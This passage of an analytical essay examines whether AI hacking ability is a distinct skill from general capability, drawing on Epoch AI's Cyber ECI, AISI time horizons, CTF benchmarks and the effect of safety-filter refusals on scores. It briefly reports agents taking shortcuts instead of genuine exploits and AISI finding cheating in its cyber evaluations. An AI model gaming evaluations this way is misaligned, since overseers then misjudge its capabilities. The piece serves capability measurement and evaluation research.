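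The scale is arbitrary because adding 10 to every C and D, or doubling every C and D while halving every slope, changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore fixes two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It finds that the best available model's score has risen by about 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

### Why the slope is not a loading

A benchmark's slope and its loading both describe how strongly scores depend on capability. The slope measures only how fast the expected score rises with capability, while the loading also depends on how widely actual scores scatter around the curve.

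Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A slope is usually shallow because the benchmark mixes tasks that weak models can solve with tasks that even strong models struggle with.

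Near its midpoint, the curve rises by α/4 per ECI point, which is 2 percentage points for WeirdML and about 5 for ARC-AGI. If the models in a sample have a standard deviation of s ECI points, and their scores scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of e, then

loading ≈ (α/4)s / √((α/4)²s² + e²).

If s = 3, capability alone would spread the scores by about 6 points on WeirdML and 16 on ARC-AGI. With invented scatter values of 3 points on WeirdML and 16 on ARC-AGI, the loadings would be 0.89 and 0.71. In this example, WeirdML is the purer measure of general capability even though its slope is shallower.

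In item response theory, the branch of test statistics behind this formula, slopes and loadings are interchangeable for single questions with right or wrong answers, because the curve already determines how random the answers are. The ECI instead uses average scores on whole benchmarks, where scatter is a separate quantity, so a slope can't be converted to a loading without it. Epoch AI's current version estimates the scatter separately for each benchmark.

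A steep slope for a CTF benchmark would therefore show that models go from failing most puzzles to solving most of them within a narrow range of general capability, but it would not rule out a large security-specific skill.

### Security benchmarks in the general index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, of which two, Cybench and ExploitBench, are dedicated security tests. For most models, the general ECI is therefore based almost entirely on non-security tests. However, a model needs only four scores to get an ECI, and if one of them is Cybench, hacking ability affects its ECI much more.

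The index predicts most benchmarks fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that it explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40, equivalent to loadings of about 0.84 and 0.90. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median rank correlation with the ECI of 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose tested models span many years, for the same reason that old models inflate a loading.

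Neither range shows where security falls. When Ho and colleagues plotted predicted against actual scores, most Cybench points were bunched at low values. A curve fitted to these points has little variation to explain and cannot show whether strong models follow the prediction. Ho and colleagues also suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which few models have done well.

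Some individual results from that period fit the index poorly. On the general ECI, o1-preview scores about 7 points higher than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o solved more Cybench puzzles in the original tests. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b scores nearly 8 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick, but Maverick did better on two of Meta's three security tests.

Ho and colleagues also examined the residuals of two other benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and similar models scored higher than predicted on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic trains more heavily for code and Google DeepMind for images. If a company trained heavily for security, its models could similarly score higher than predicted on Cybench and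 ExploitBench.

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is another widely quoted composite. The Artificial Analysis benchmarks in the 156-model study and in Zhu's matrix include coding and command-line work but no dedicated security test. An index built from such benchmarks is a poor measure of hacking ability, but it can be compared with security scores without overlap inflating the correlation. Including a benchmark in an index inflates the correlation between them because the benchmark's noise becomes part of the index. If ten benchmarks each load 0.85 on a single factor, each one correlates at 0.83 with the average of the other nine and at 0.87 with the average of all ten. With 59 benchmarks the inflation is less than 0.01, so including Cybench in the ECI has little effect on their correlation.

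### How Epoch AI builds the Cyber ECI

Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering. To calculate one, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates every model's capability using only the benchmarks in that domain. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, but performs below that level on other benchmarks.

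The same procedure wouldn't work for cybersecurity, because two benchmarks are too few. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the Cyber ECI starts with a new fit that combines the general benchmarks with 34 additional cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI then holds the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed at their values from this fit and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores.

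The June 2026 analysis describes its inputs as about fifteen benchmarks. Most of the apparent discrepancy between that figure and 34 probably comes from how the benchmarks are counted. OpenAI reports a separate pass or fail for each of its own 15 simulated networks, and the UK institute's CTF suite counts as four benchmarks. Counting these and similar items separately gives a total close to 34.

If so, the way Epoch AI splits the tests affects the results. Ho and colleagues point out that dividing one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight. Fifteen pass-or-fail results from OpenAI's networks could outweigh ExploitGym, whose 898 flaws count as one score. They would also affect only OpenAI's models, since no other company's models have taken those tests.

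The inputs also differ in how many attempts they allow. A model passes one of OpenAI's networks if any of 16 attempts succeeds, while SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's set of 405 hacked cryptocurrency contracts, allows eight. The method can treat a benchmark that allows more attempts as an easier one, as long as every model benefits equally. One input, NL2Bash, requires models to translate plain English into shell commands, so it tests a skill that hackers use more than it tests hacking.

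Epoch AI also corrects for flawed tasks before fitting by treating the practical ceilings of CyberGym and ExploitGym as perfect scores. The exact ceiling for ExploitGym makes little difference as long as it is at least 50%.

### What rescaling removes

Suppose that every language model hacks as if it were 10 ECI points weaker than it is in general. The Cyber ECI would not reveal this, because

(C − 10) − D = C − (D + 10).

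If every model were 10 points weaker at cyber tasks than in general, the joint fit would estimate each cyber benchmark's difficulty as 10 points higher, and the models' Cyber ECIs would still match their general ones. A uniform strength would be absorbed into the difficulty estimates in the same way. The two indices therefore cannot measure the average gap between general and cyber capability.

The fixed points also remove any difference in pace between cyber and general capability. Both scales put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the Cyber ECI would show a 20-point rise between them even if hacking skill had improved twice as fast as general capability. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against using its domain indices to compare long-run progress. The Cyber ECI can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a company whose models' cyber scores go from below their general scores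 to above them.

Using two models as fixed points distorts other models' scores if one of the two is unusual. Suppose GPT-5 were slightly weak at hacking and its Cyber ECI should be 147. Fixing it at 150 stretches the 17-point gap between it and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is fixed at 130, to 20 points. A later model whose hacking skill exactly matched its general ECI of 155 would then get a Cyber ECI of 130 + 25 × 20/17 = 159.4, and would seem to have a 4-point advantage in security.

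A small index based on Cybench alone illustrates such differences. It sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, as Epoch AI does, and Claude Opus 4.5 at 150, its general score. The two models solved 15% and 89% of the puzzles, respectively. A logistic curve through these two results has a slope of 0.19 (a rise of 3.83 in log-odds over 20 points) and a difficulty of 139. Inverting the curve converts the other models' Cybench scores into ECI points.

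| Model | General ECI (90% interval) | Cybench score | Cybench score in ECI points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 126.9 (121.0 to 128.7) | 5% | 123.7 | −3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130 (fixed) | 15% | 130 (fixed) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 (129.9 to 138.7) | 20% | 131.8 | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 (148.0 to 152.7) | 89% | 150.0 (fixed) | 0 |
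| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 152.2 (149.9 to 154.3) | 96% | 155.6 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3 to 156.6) | 100% | no finite value | – |

The gaps between the cyber and general indices are weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is unusually good at hacking for its general capability, or that GPT-4o mini is unusually bad at it. Near the ends of the curve, small changes in score produce large changes in estimated capability. Solving one more puzzle would have raised GPT-4o mini's cyber index by 2.3 points and removed most of its gap. If Sonnet 4.6 had scored 93% instead of 96%, its cyber index would be 152.6, almost exactly its general ECI. The test conditions also differed between the older and newer models.

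The real Cyber ECI is less fragile because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI also gives a model a domain index only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain. Still, a model's Cyber ECI could be a few points above its general ECI because the model had security training or because it is good at coding and long agentic tasks in general. Its developer may also have tested it more generously than others did, or it may have been lucky on a few benchmarks. Another source of error is that the published general ECI uses a newer statistical method than the Cyber ECI, and the two don't always update together.

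Epoch AI's software-engineering index could help test the second explanation. If a model's Cyber ECI is well above its general ECI but close to its software-engineering ECI, coding skill is probably enough to explain the gap. A model whose Cyber ECI is well above both would be more interesting. Favourable test conditions could still explain a single model's result, so the pattern would be more convincing if it recurred on benchmarks from several organisations.

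### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

In June 2026, Epoch AI used the Cyber ECI to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. Epoch fitted a straight line to the cyber scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview's largest gains were on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the UK institute's simulated networks and SCONE-Bench.

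Most of these benchmarks test the exploitation of known flaws, so the lead is little evidence of skill at finding new ones. The lead is also specific to the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. An earlier checkpoint, saved before training had finished, was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Comparing general scores for the two checkpoints would show whether the last stage of training improved the model broadly or mainly at hacking, but Epoch AI has no general ECI for the earlier one.

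A model's lead over the time trend in cyber capability is evidence of a cyber residual only if it exceeds the same model's lead on the general ECI. A model that is 7 months ahead in everything will also be 7 months ahead in hacking, even with no special security skill.

Epoch AI's published scores put GPT-5.5 about half a month ahead of the trend on the general ECI. Seven models set a new record on that index between March 2025 and March 2026, excluding the more expensive Pro versions of OpenAI's models. A straight line through their scores rises by 12 points per year and reaches 158.2 on GPT-5.5's release date. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, with a 90% interval of 156.4 to 161.5, which corresponds to anything from 2 months behind the trend to 3 months ahead. Including the Pro versions and starting the line in September 2024 puts GPT-5.5 slightly behind the trend.

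GPT-5.5 was therefore 2 or 3 months further ahead in hacking than in general capability. This weakly suggests a positive cyber residual, but the two intervals overlap and the difference is only about 3 ECI points. An unusual fixed point or OpenAI's own test conditions could produce that gap.

Mythos Preview has no published general ECI. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index for the model, but used a mix of internal and external benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's evaluations, so the result isn't on Epoch AI's scale. The general trend line was at 157.7 when the model came out in April. For general capability to explain its 7-month cyber lead, the model would have to be equally far ahead of that line, with a general ECI of about 165. The lead's interval of 3 to 13 months corresponds to scores from 161 to 171.

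No model in Epoch AI's list had reached 165 by the start of August 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored highest at 162.5. If Mythos Preview was already at that level in April, it was about 5 months ahead in general capability, which is within the interval for its cyber lead. General capability could then account for most, and possibly all, of the cyber lead.

The gap in exploit building between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is a reason to doubt that general capability fully accounts for cyber capability. Opus 5 has a general ECI of 161.6, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. If Mythos Preview had roughly the same general capability as Opus 5, its exploit scores were higher than that capability would predict.

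### Time horizons for hacking and for software

Time horizons measure progress in human working time. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, run a model on tasks of many lengths, and fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

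METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the method for software tasks. Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated general capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of its METR horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied the method to hacking. It combined five benchmarks, with tasks ranging from shell commands that take an expert a second to a Cybench puzzle that took the first team to solve it 25 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later applied the method to its private suite. The newest figures below come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which uses the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

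| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | software | 50% | 7 months |
| Peters, mid-2025 | hacking | 50% | 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | hacking | 80% | 4.7 months |
| METR data since late 2024, as estimated by AISI | software | 80% | 4.2 months |

The latest doubling times for hacking and software are very close. AISI estimates 4.7 months for hacking, and leaving out any one model moves that estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure. The ECI implies a similar rate. When Epoch AI launched it, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

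Equal growth rates are consistent with both the deep and the contingent explanation of the general factor. Growth rates track the best models over time, so they can't show whether, among models released in the same month, the one best at programming is also the best at hacking.

The horizons differed much more in length than in growth rate. In mid-2025, Peters found a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes for hacking, while METR's horizon for software was about an hour. Unlike the Cyber ECI, time horizons can show an average gap between two domains, but the size of the gap depends on whose times serve as the human baseline. Peters based many of his human times on the first team to solve each Cybench puzzle, and these teams were among the fastest in the world. If they worked five times as fast as the professionals METR timed, a 6-minute horizon would be 30 minutes by METR's standard. The doubling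 time would stay the same, because the correction multiplies every horizon by five.

Part of the gap may be real. Peters suggests that hacking involves long exploration with little feedback, and that one wrong step can ruin an exploit, whereas a programmer can usually find and correct a mistake.

Peters also found that the small model o4-mini had a slightly longer horizon than o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he attributed mostly to chance. The three models' general ECIs support this explanation, because they are within about 1.2 points of one another and so give little reason to expect any particular order.

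According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the trend in hacking horizons. Mythos Preview seems to have been ahead of the trend in software too, since including it shortens the doubling time in METR's data from 4.2 to 4.0 months. The lead over the trend may well be larger in hacking than in software, but AISI's suite is too easy to measure the lead in hacking. Only six of its tasks take a person 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time. These results are consistent with an 80% horizon of either 12 hours or several weeks.

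AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and because success rates without the limit are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit holds back the newest models most, because they benefit more than older ones from extra tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, which are hard enough that the two models' results differ. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, although with so few attempts the gap could easily be chance.

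## Comparisons between kinds of security task

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI and AISI's time horizons both measure hacking as a single skill. Whether it is one depends on how strongly scores on different security tasks correlate. If scores on a CTF set and an exploit benchmark correlate no more than their general loadings and shared coding skill predict, each might still measure a real security skill, but the two skills would be different and there would be no common cyber factor.

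Few published scores allow this comparison. Six models took two of the CTF sets in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, and their rankings on the two sets correlate at 0.75. Across the 13 models that Pimpale and colleagues tested, scores on Cybench and a bug-fixing benchmark correlate at 0.89. Although the second correlation is higher, neither figure is precise enough to show that a CTF set agrees better with a coding test than with another CTF set.

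### Correlations from a few models

Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r between two benchmarks that share n models. It converts r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

For r = 0.80 and ten models, z is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.36 to 1.84. This corresponds to a correlation between 0.34 and 0.95, which means the two benchmarks could share from 12% to 90% of their variance.

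The same formula gives an interval of −0.15 to 0.97 for the correlation between the two CTF sets, and 0.67 to 0.97 for the correlation between Cybench and bug fixing. The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula assumes that the models are independent and several come from the same companies.

Berriche and colleagues found weak rank agreements across ten models, and these estimates are also very uncertain. Kendall's τ was 0.29 for severity rating, with an interval of −0.23 to 0.68, and 0.24 for attacker naming, with an interval of −0.28 to 0.65. Both intervals come from a version of Fisher's method for τ. For hands-on tests, CAIBench and AISI publish scores but no rank correlations between benchmarks.

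More models would help, but many would be needed. In the earlier bifactor example, two CTF benchmarks correlated at 0.90, whereas general capability alone predicted 0.81. Even if the general loadings were known exactly, it would take about 36 independent models for the interval around 0.90 to exclude 0.81.

### Knowledge tests, puzzles and contests

CAIBench, which the company Alias Robotics published in 2025, covers the widest range of security tasks. It combines more than 10,000 items in five categories: knowledge questions, CTF puzzles, practice networks, attack-and-defence contests, and a test of finding personal data in text. The table gives percentage scores for the models that were tested on at least two of the CTF sets. Alias0 and alias1 are the company's own models.

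| Model | CyberMetric (knowledge) | Weakness matching (knowledge) | Basic CTFs | Cybench | Practice networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89 | 74 | 67 | 31 | 50 |
| alias0 | 88 | 74 | 67 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 61 | 58 | 28 | 60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 63 | 45 | 10 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | – | 75 | 46 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 54 | 18 | – |

Scores were lower still in less familiar settings. The model alias1 solved six of 27 puzzles about hacking robots. In the attack-and-defence contests, each team had one agent defending its own copy of a vulnerable system while another tried to break into the opponent's copy. GPT-5 won 40% of its contests, alias1 won 25% and Claude Sonnet 4 won 20%. CAIBench presents these results as a gap between knowing about security and being able to apply that knowledge.

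The contest results are weak evidence for that gap, because a win rate depends on the opponent. About 45% of the contests were ties, and every win for one team is a loss for another, so the average win rate had to be about 27% however good the models were. A 25% win rate therefore can't be compared directly with an 89% score on a knowledge test.

The comparison with Cybench is more informative because four models have scores on both Cybench and CyberMetric. Their scores span 21 points on Cybench but only 2 on CyberMetric, which makes security knowledge look almost unrelated to hacking skill.

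A ceiling effect could produce much of this difference. In log-odds, the four Cybench scores run from −2.20 (10%) to −0.80 (31%), a range of 1.40. If the models differed by as much in security knowledge and the weakest scored 87% on CyberMetric, the strongest would score 96%. The spread would shrink from 21 points to 9 because the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to percentages flattens near the top. If a tenth of the questions were also faulty, so that no model could score above 90%, the strongest would score 89%, which would give the 2-point spread in the table. A ceiling that low is a guess, though. Berriche and colleagues confirmed wrong answer keys in seven of their eight benchmarks, but not in CyberMetric.

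A ceiling can't explain the scores on weakness matching, because models still have plenty of room to improve on that task and a ceiling would shrink the differences between them, not reverse them. GPT-5 scored 13 points below alias0 on weakness matching but solved 10 Cybench puzzles to alias0's 5 and did twice as well on the practice networks. This looks like a real difference between knowledge and hands-on skill. It could also be a formatting problem, since the official scoring script ignored unreadable answers on weakness matching.

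### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* classifies finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. It describes coding and cyber skills as probably highly correlated, and it leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not unique to security. But the classification sorts tasks by their goals, and models can rank in the same order on two tasks with different goals.

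Claude Mythos Preview suggests that exploit development and vulnerability discovery can improve at different rates. Epoch AI concluded in June 2026 that the model was clearly a large advance in exploit development, where its Cyber ECI was well above the trend, but was less sure about discovery. Because there was no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April, when Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, and 262% above it in May.

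Either a better model or more searching could explain the rise. A count 262% above average is 3.6 times the average. Organisations could have reached it with no improvement in skill by spending 3.6 times as much on AI searches, if each dollar found as many flaws as before. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners. One partner, Mozilla, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Another, Palo Alto Networks, said that the latest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Neither company's report compares old and new models on the same code with the same budget.

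The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less dramatic. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers accepted only one, which was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was much better at finding problems than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. But those tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous 8 to 10 months, so the result may reflect how few flaws were left more than how well Mythos Preview can find them.

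Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in discovery were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Part of the reason is that it can check whether a suspected flaw is real by trying to build an exploit. If so, a discovery test that penalises false alarms would partly measure exploit development, and scores on discovery and exploit-development tests would correlate more strongly than the separate skills do.

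Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that small, cheap models can do much of the work of finding security flaws. He works for AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding them. He isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small open models. All eight found a memory error in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, gpt-oss-120b reconstructed the whole problem, while Qwen3 32B classed the code as robust. The smaller gpt-oss-20b correctly classed a piece of harmless but vulnerable-looking code as safe, but gpt-oss-120b and many larger commercial models got it wrong. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best for cybersecurity.

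These rankings are less surprising than they look, because each test is a single item. Suppose one skill drives performance on every security task and each item correlates at 0.50 with that skill. Any two items then correlate at only 0.25, so the best model on one item will often do badly on another. But the average of 40 items correlates at 0.96 with the skill. Models can therefore have very uneven results on individual flaws and still rank consistently on a benchmark.

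The FreeBSD result also overstates how well the models detect flaws. After a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a vulnerability in the corrected code, Fort ran six models three times on each version. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. A model that called everything vulnerable would have passed the original test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* also points out that isolating the code made the task easier, because a real search has to find the suspicious function among thousands. Replying in its comments, Fort called the tests toy experiments and pointed instead to the flaws that AISLE's full system has found in software such as curl and OpenSSL. That system includes expert-built tools, so its record doesn't show how much the model contributes.

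Exploit development separated the models more clearly. Fort asked them how to fit an attack into the limited space that the FreeBSD flaw allows. None found Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed alternatives, which he did not test.

Evidence from the second half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5's shortfall in exploit building, fits the same pattern. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. The model scored 32% for reaching intermediate levels of control but did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

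A single skill could also produce these results. If finding flaws is easier than exploiting them, weaker models will catch up on discovery first, just as they reach the lower levels of ExploitBench before the top one. To show that the skills are distinct, researchers would need to find models that rank in the opposite order on the two tasks, or find that exploit scores are poor predictors of discovery scores on tests of similar difficulty.

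### Categories of CTF puzzle

CTF puzzles fall into categories such as cryptography, web attacks, forensics (recovering evidence from files), reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and binary exploitation (taking control of such a program). In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) describe when models learned to solve puzzles in three of these categories. They drew on published benchmarks, competitions from the 2025–26 season, their own play and three interviews.

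| Category | Progress by mid-2026 | What still resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | fell first | advanced lattice and elliptic-curve problems |
| Web | still changing | flaws in one application's own logic, timing-dependent bugs |
| Binary exploitation | held out longest, then fell fastest | the hardest operating-system kernel puzzles |

Cryptography puzzles were easy for models because they consist mostly of text and code that a model can test locally. Binary exploitation was harder for early models because they couldn't operate a debugger. Results improved quickly once agents could run such tools, and at the 2026 qualifiers for DiceCTF, a leading competition, models solved all but one of the binary-exploitation challenges. In the benchmarks that Macaulay and colleagues reviewed, models also did well in forensics when they worked without tools, and worse in reverse engineering when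 the code was deliberately obscured. Agent tools raised scores in every category, most of all in web challenges.

This sequence shows which categories are harder, but a common cyber factor depends on whether models rank in the same order in each one. If three models scored 80%, 60% and 40% in cryptography and 45%, 25% and 5% in binary exploitation, the scores would correlate perfectly despite the 35-point gap. The sequence does suggest that skill at using tools, which coding agents also need, raised scores across all the categories. Macaulay and colleagues attribute some of the remaining differences to training material. For example, models are unexpectedly strong at attacking browsers, which is very hard for people but has a large public research literature.

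There is less evidence on individual models. When Meta tested four models on Cybench, some scored higher on the hard puzzles than on the medium ones, and Meta suggests that certain hard puzzles may have happened to suit them. In CAIBench, Qwen3-32B had the lowest overall score on both CTF sets but solved a beginner's binary-exploitation puzzle that alias0 failed. Each model had only one attempt per puzzle, so this could easily be luck.

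The Stanford AIMS Lab matrix for NYU CTF Bench would allow a better test. The lab doesn't publish correlations between categories, but they could be calculated by sorting the 400 puzzles by category. With only 15 submissions, however, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 would run from 0.49 to 0.93.

Two CTF scores can also measure different things because models don't always solve puzzles as intended. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined the steps that six models took on four CTF sets and separated genuine exploits from shortcuts. The median model recovered 87% of the flags on a set from Hack The Box and 79% on InterCode-CTF, but 81% and 64% of those recoveries, respectively, were genuine. Multiplying the figures suggests that models properly solved about 70% of the first set and 51% of the second, which widens the gap between the sets from 8 points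 to about 20. Among runs that recovered a flag, 89% of the genuine ones reached the exploitation stage, compared with 42% of those that used shortcuts.

Shortcuts could strengthen or weaken the correlation between CTF sets. If some models are generally better at finding shortcuts, their scores will rise on every set that allows them, which could look like a cyber factor. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the problem isn't limited to public puzzles.

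### Single tasks and simulated networks

AISI tests many models on both CTF-style tasks, which test one skill at a time, and simulated networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level CTFs. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

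Networks can separate models that look almost identical on single tasks. Suppose that a model completes each step with probability p and stops at its first failure. On average it completes

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p) steps.

A model with p = 0.95 completes 15 steps on average and finishes the network 19% of the time. With p = 0.98, it completes 23 steps and finishes 52% of the time. On separate tasks that are each as hard as one step, the two models would score 95% and 98%. A model can therefore have a large lead on networks without having an additional skill.

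A change in the ranking of models is harder to explain this way, because a more reliable model should do better on both tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found such a change in July 2026. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 single tasks, with five attempts each, and on a network called The Last Ones, with ten runs. On the single tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 was only level with Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other networks.

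GLM-5.2's drop is small enough that one skill could explain it, since a slight difference in reliability on single tasks becomes a large one over 32 steps. V4-Pro's drop is harder to explain this way, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest hacking models even when it was new. If Sonnet 4.5 is also weaker than V4-Pro on single tasks, the two models rank in opposite orders on single tasks and networks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and it did not adjust its test setup to get the best out of the open models.

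Kimi K3's results are more consistent. In the joint evaluation with CAISI, it beat GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench (32% against 24%) and The Last Ones (17 steps against 11), and was well behind the best American models on both. But two unrelated rankings of three competitors would match by chance one time in six, so this agreement is weak evidence that the two tasks are related. CAISI also uses ExploitBench alone to place Kimi K3 on an overall scale of cyber capability. That placement is reliable only if exploit development predicts other hacking skills well, and the scale could misplace a model with results as uneven as V4-Pro's.

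AISI can't tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked the security skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long task. Testing them on long software projects that involve no hacking would help to separate the two explanations. If V4-Pro fell behind Sonnet 4.5 there too, its weakness on networks would probably reflect a general agent factor. If it kept up, the networks would be measuring a security skill that the single tasks miss.

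## Experiments that change the test and keep the model fixed

A model may score lower on a security benchmark than its general capability predicts because it lacks a security skill, refused some tasks, ran out of tokens or struggled with the test software. Rerunning the same model with a different set-up helps to separate these explanations, because the model's skill has not changed.

A change that affects every model equally leaves the loadings as they were. Residuals appear when it helps some models more than others.

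### Refusals

Developers train models to decline some hacking requests, and some also run filters that block a request before the model can act on it. Benchmarks usually count a refused task as a failure. In an early example, the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) tested 14 models on 15 hacking challenges. OpenAI's o1 models did poorly, and the paper warned that safety filters had hidden what those models could do.

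Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found much larger effects. They gave each model three attempts at each of 39 Cybench puzzles, usually capped at $2.10 per attempt. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because a filter stopped all 117 of its attempts before it used a tool. The same model earned 88% of the points on BOTS v1, a defensive test in which it searched a company's logs to reconstruct two past attacks.

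OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, of which Sol is the largest. Kassianik and colleagues tested all three before and after OpenAI verified their account in July 2026.

| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | BOTS before | BOTS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

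Before verification, Sol refused 106 of its 117 Cybench attempts, while Terra refused 39 and Luna 10. Sol rose from last of the three models to first after verification. Verification can't explain every change in the table, because all three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS, where they had refused nothing before. Kassianik and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a controlled experiment, because the two sets of runs took place at different times and OpenAI's servers may have behaved differently. Still, Sol's 78-point gain on Cybench is far larger than any drop on BOTS.

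Their published scores also show how refusals can lower the correlation between benchmarks. Fourteen models took both BOTS and Cybench with the $2.10 cap. With the first set of GPT-5.6 results, the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.21. Leaving out Fable 5 raises this to 0.41, and switching to the second set of GPT-5.6 results raises it to 0.86. Without three weak models, that last figure would be 0.36. Even so, access restrictions on a few models were enough to make an offensive and a defensive test look almost unrelated.

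Excluding refused attempts from the average doesn't reliably correct for refusals. Before verification, Sol succeeded on all 11 attempts it didn't refuse and Terra on 77 of 78 (99%), but both later scored about 86%. The filters may have let through mostly easy puzzles. Some attempts counted as refusals may also have been ordinary failures, because Kassianik and colleagues included any failed attempt that ended in an apology or a statement of inability. In the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, many apologies came from models that had tried and failed.

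### How refusals can look like a cyber factor

The five invented models below all have exactly the hacking ability that their general capability predicts. Models 3 and 5 refuse 30% of the CTF tasks, chosen at random, so they lose 30% of their scores.

| Model | General score | CTF score without refusals | CTF score with refusals |
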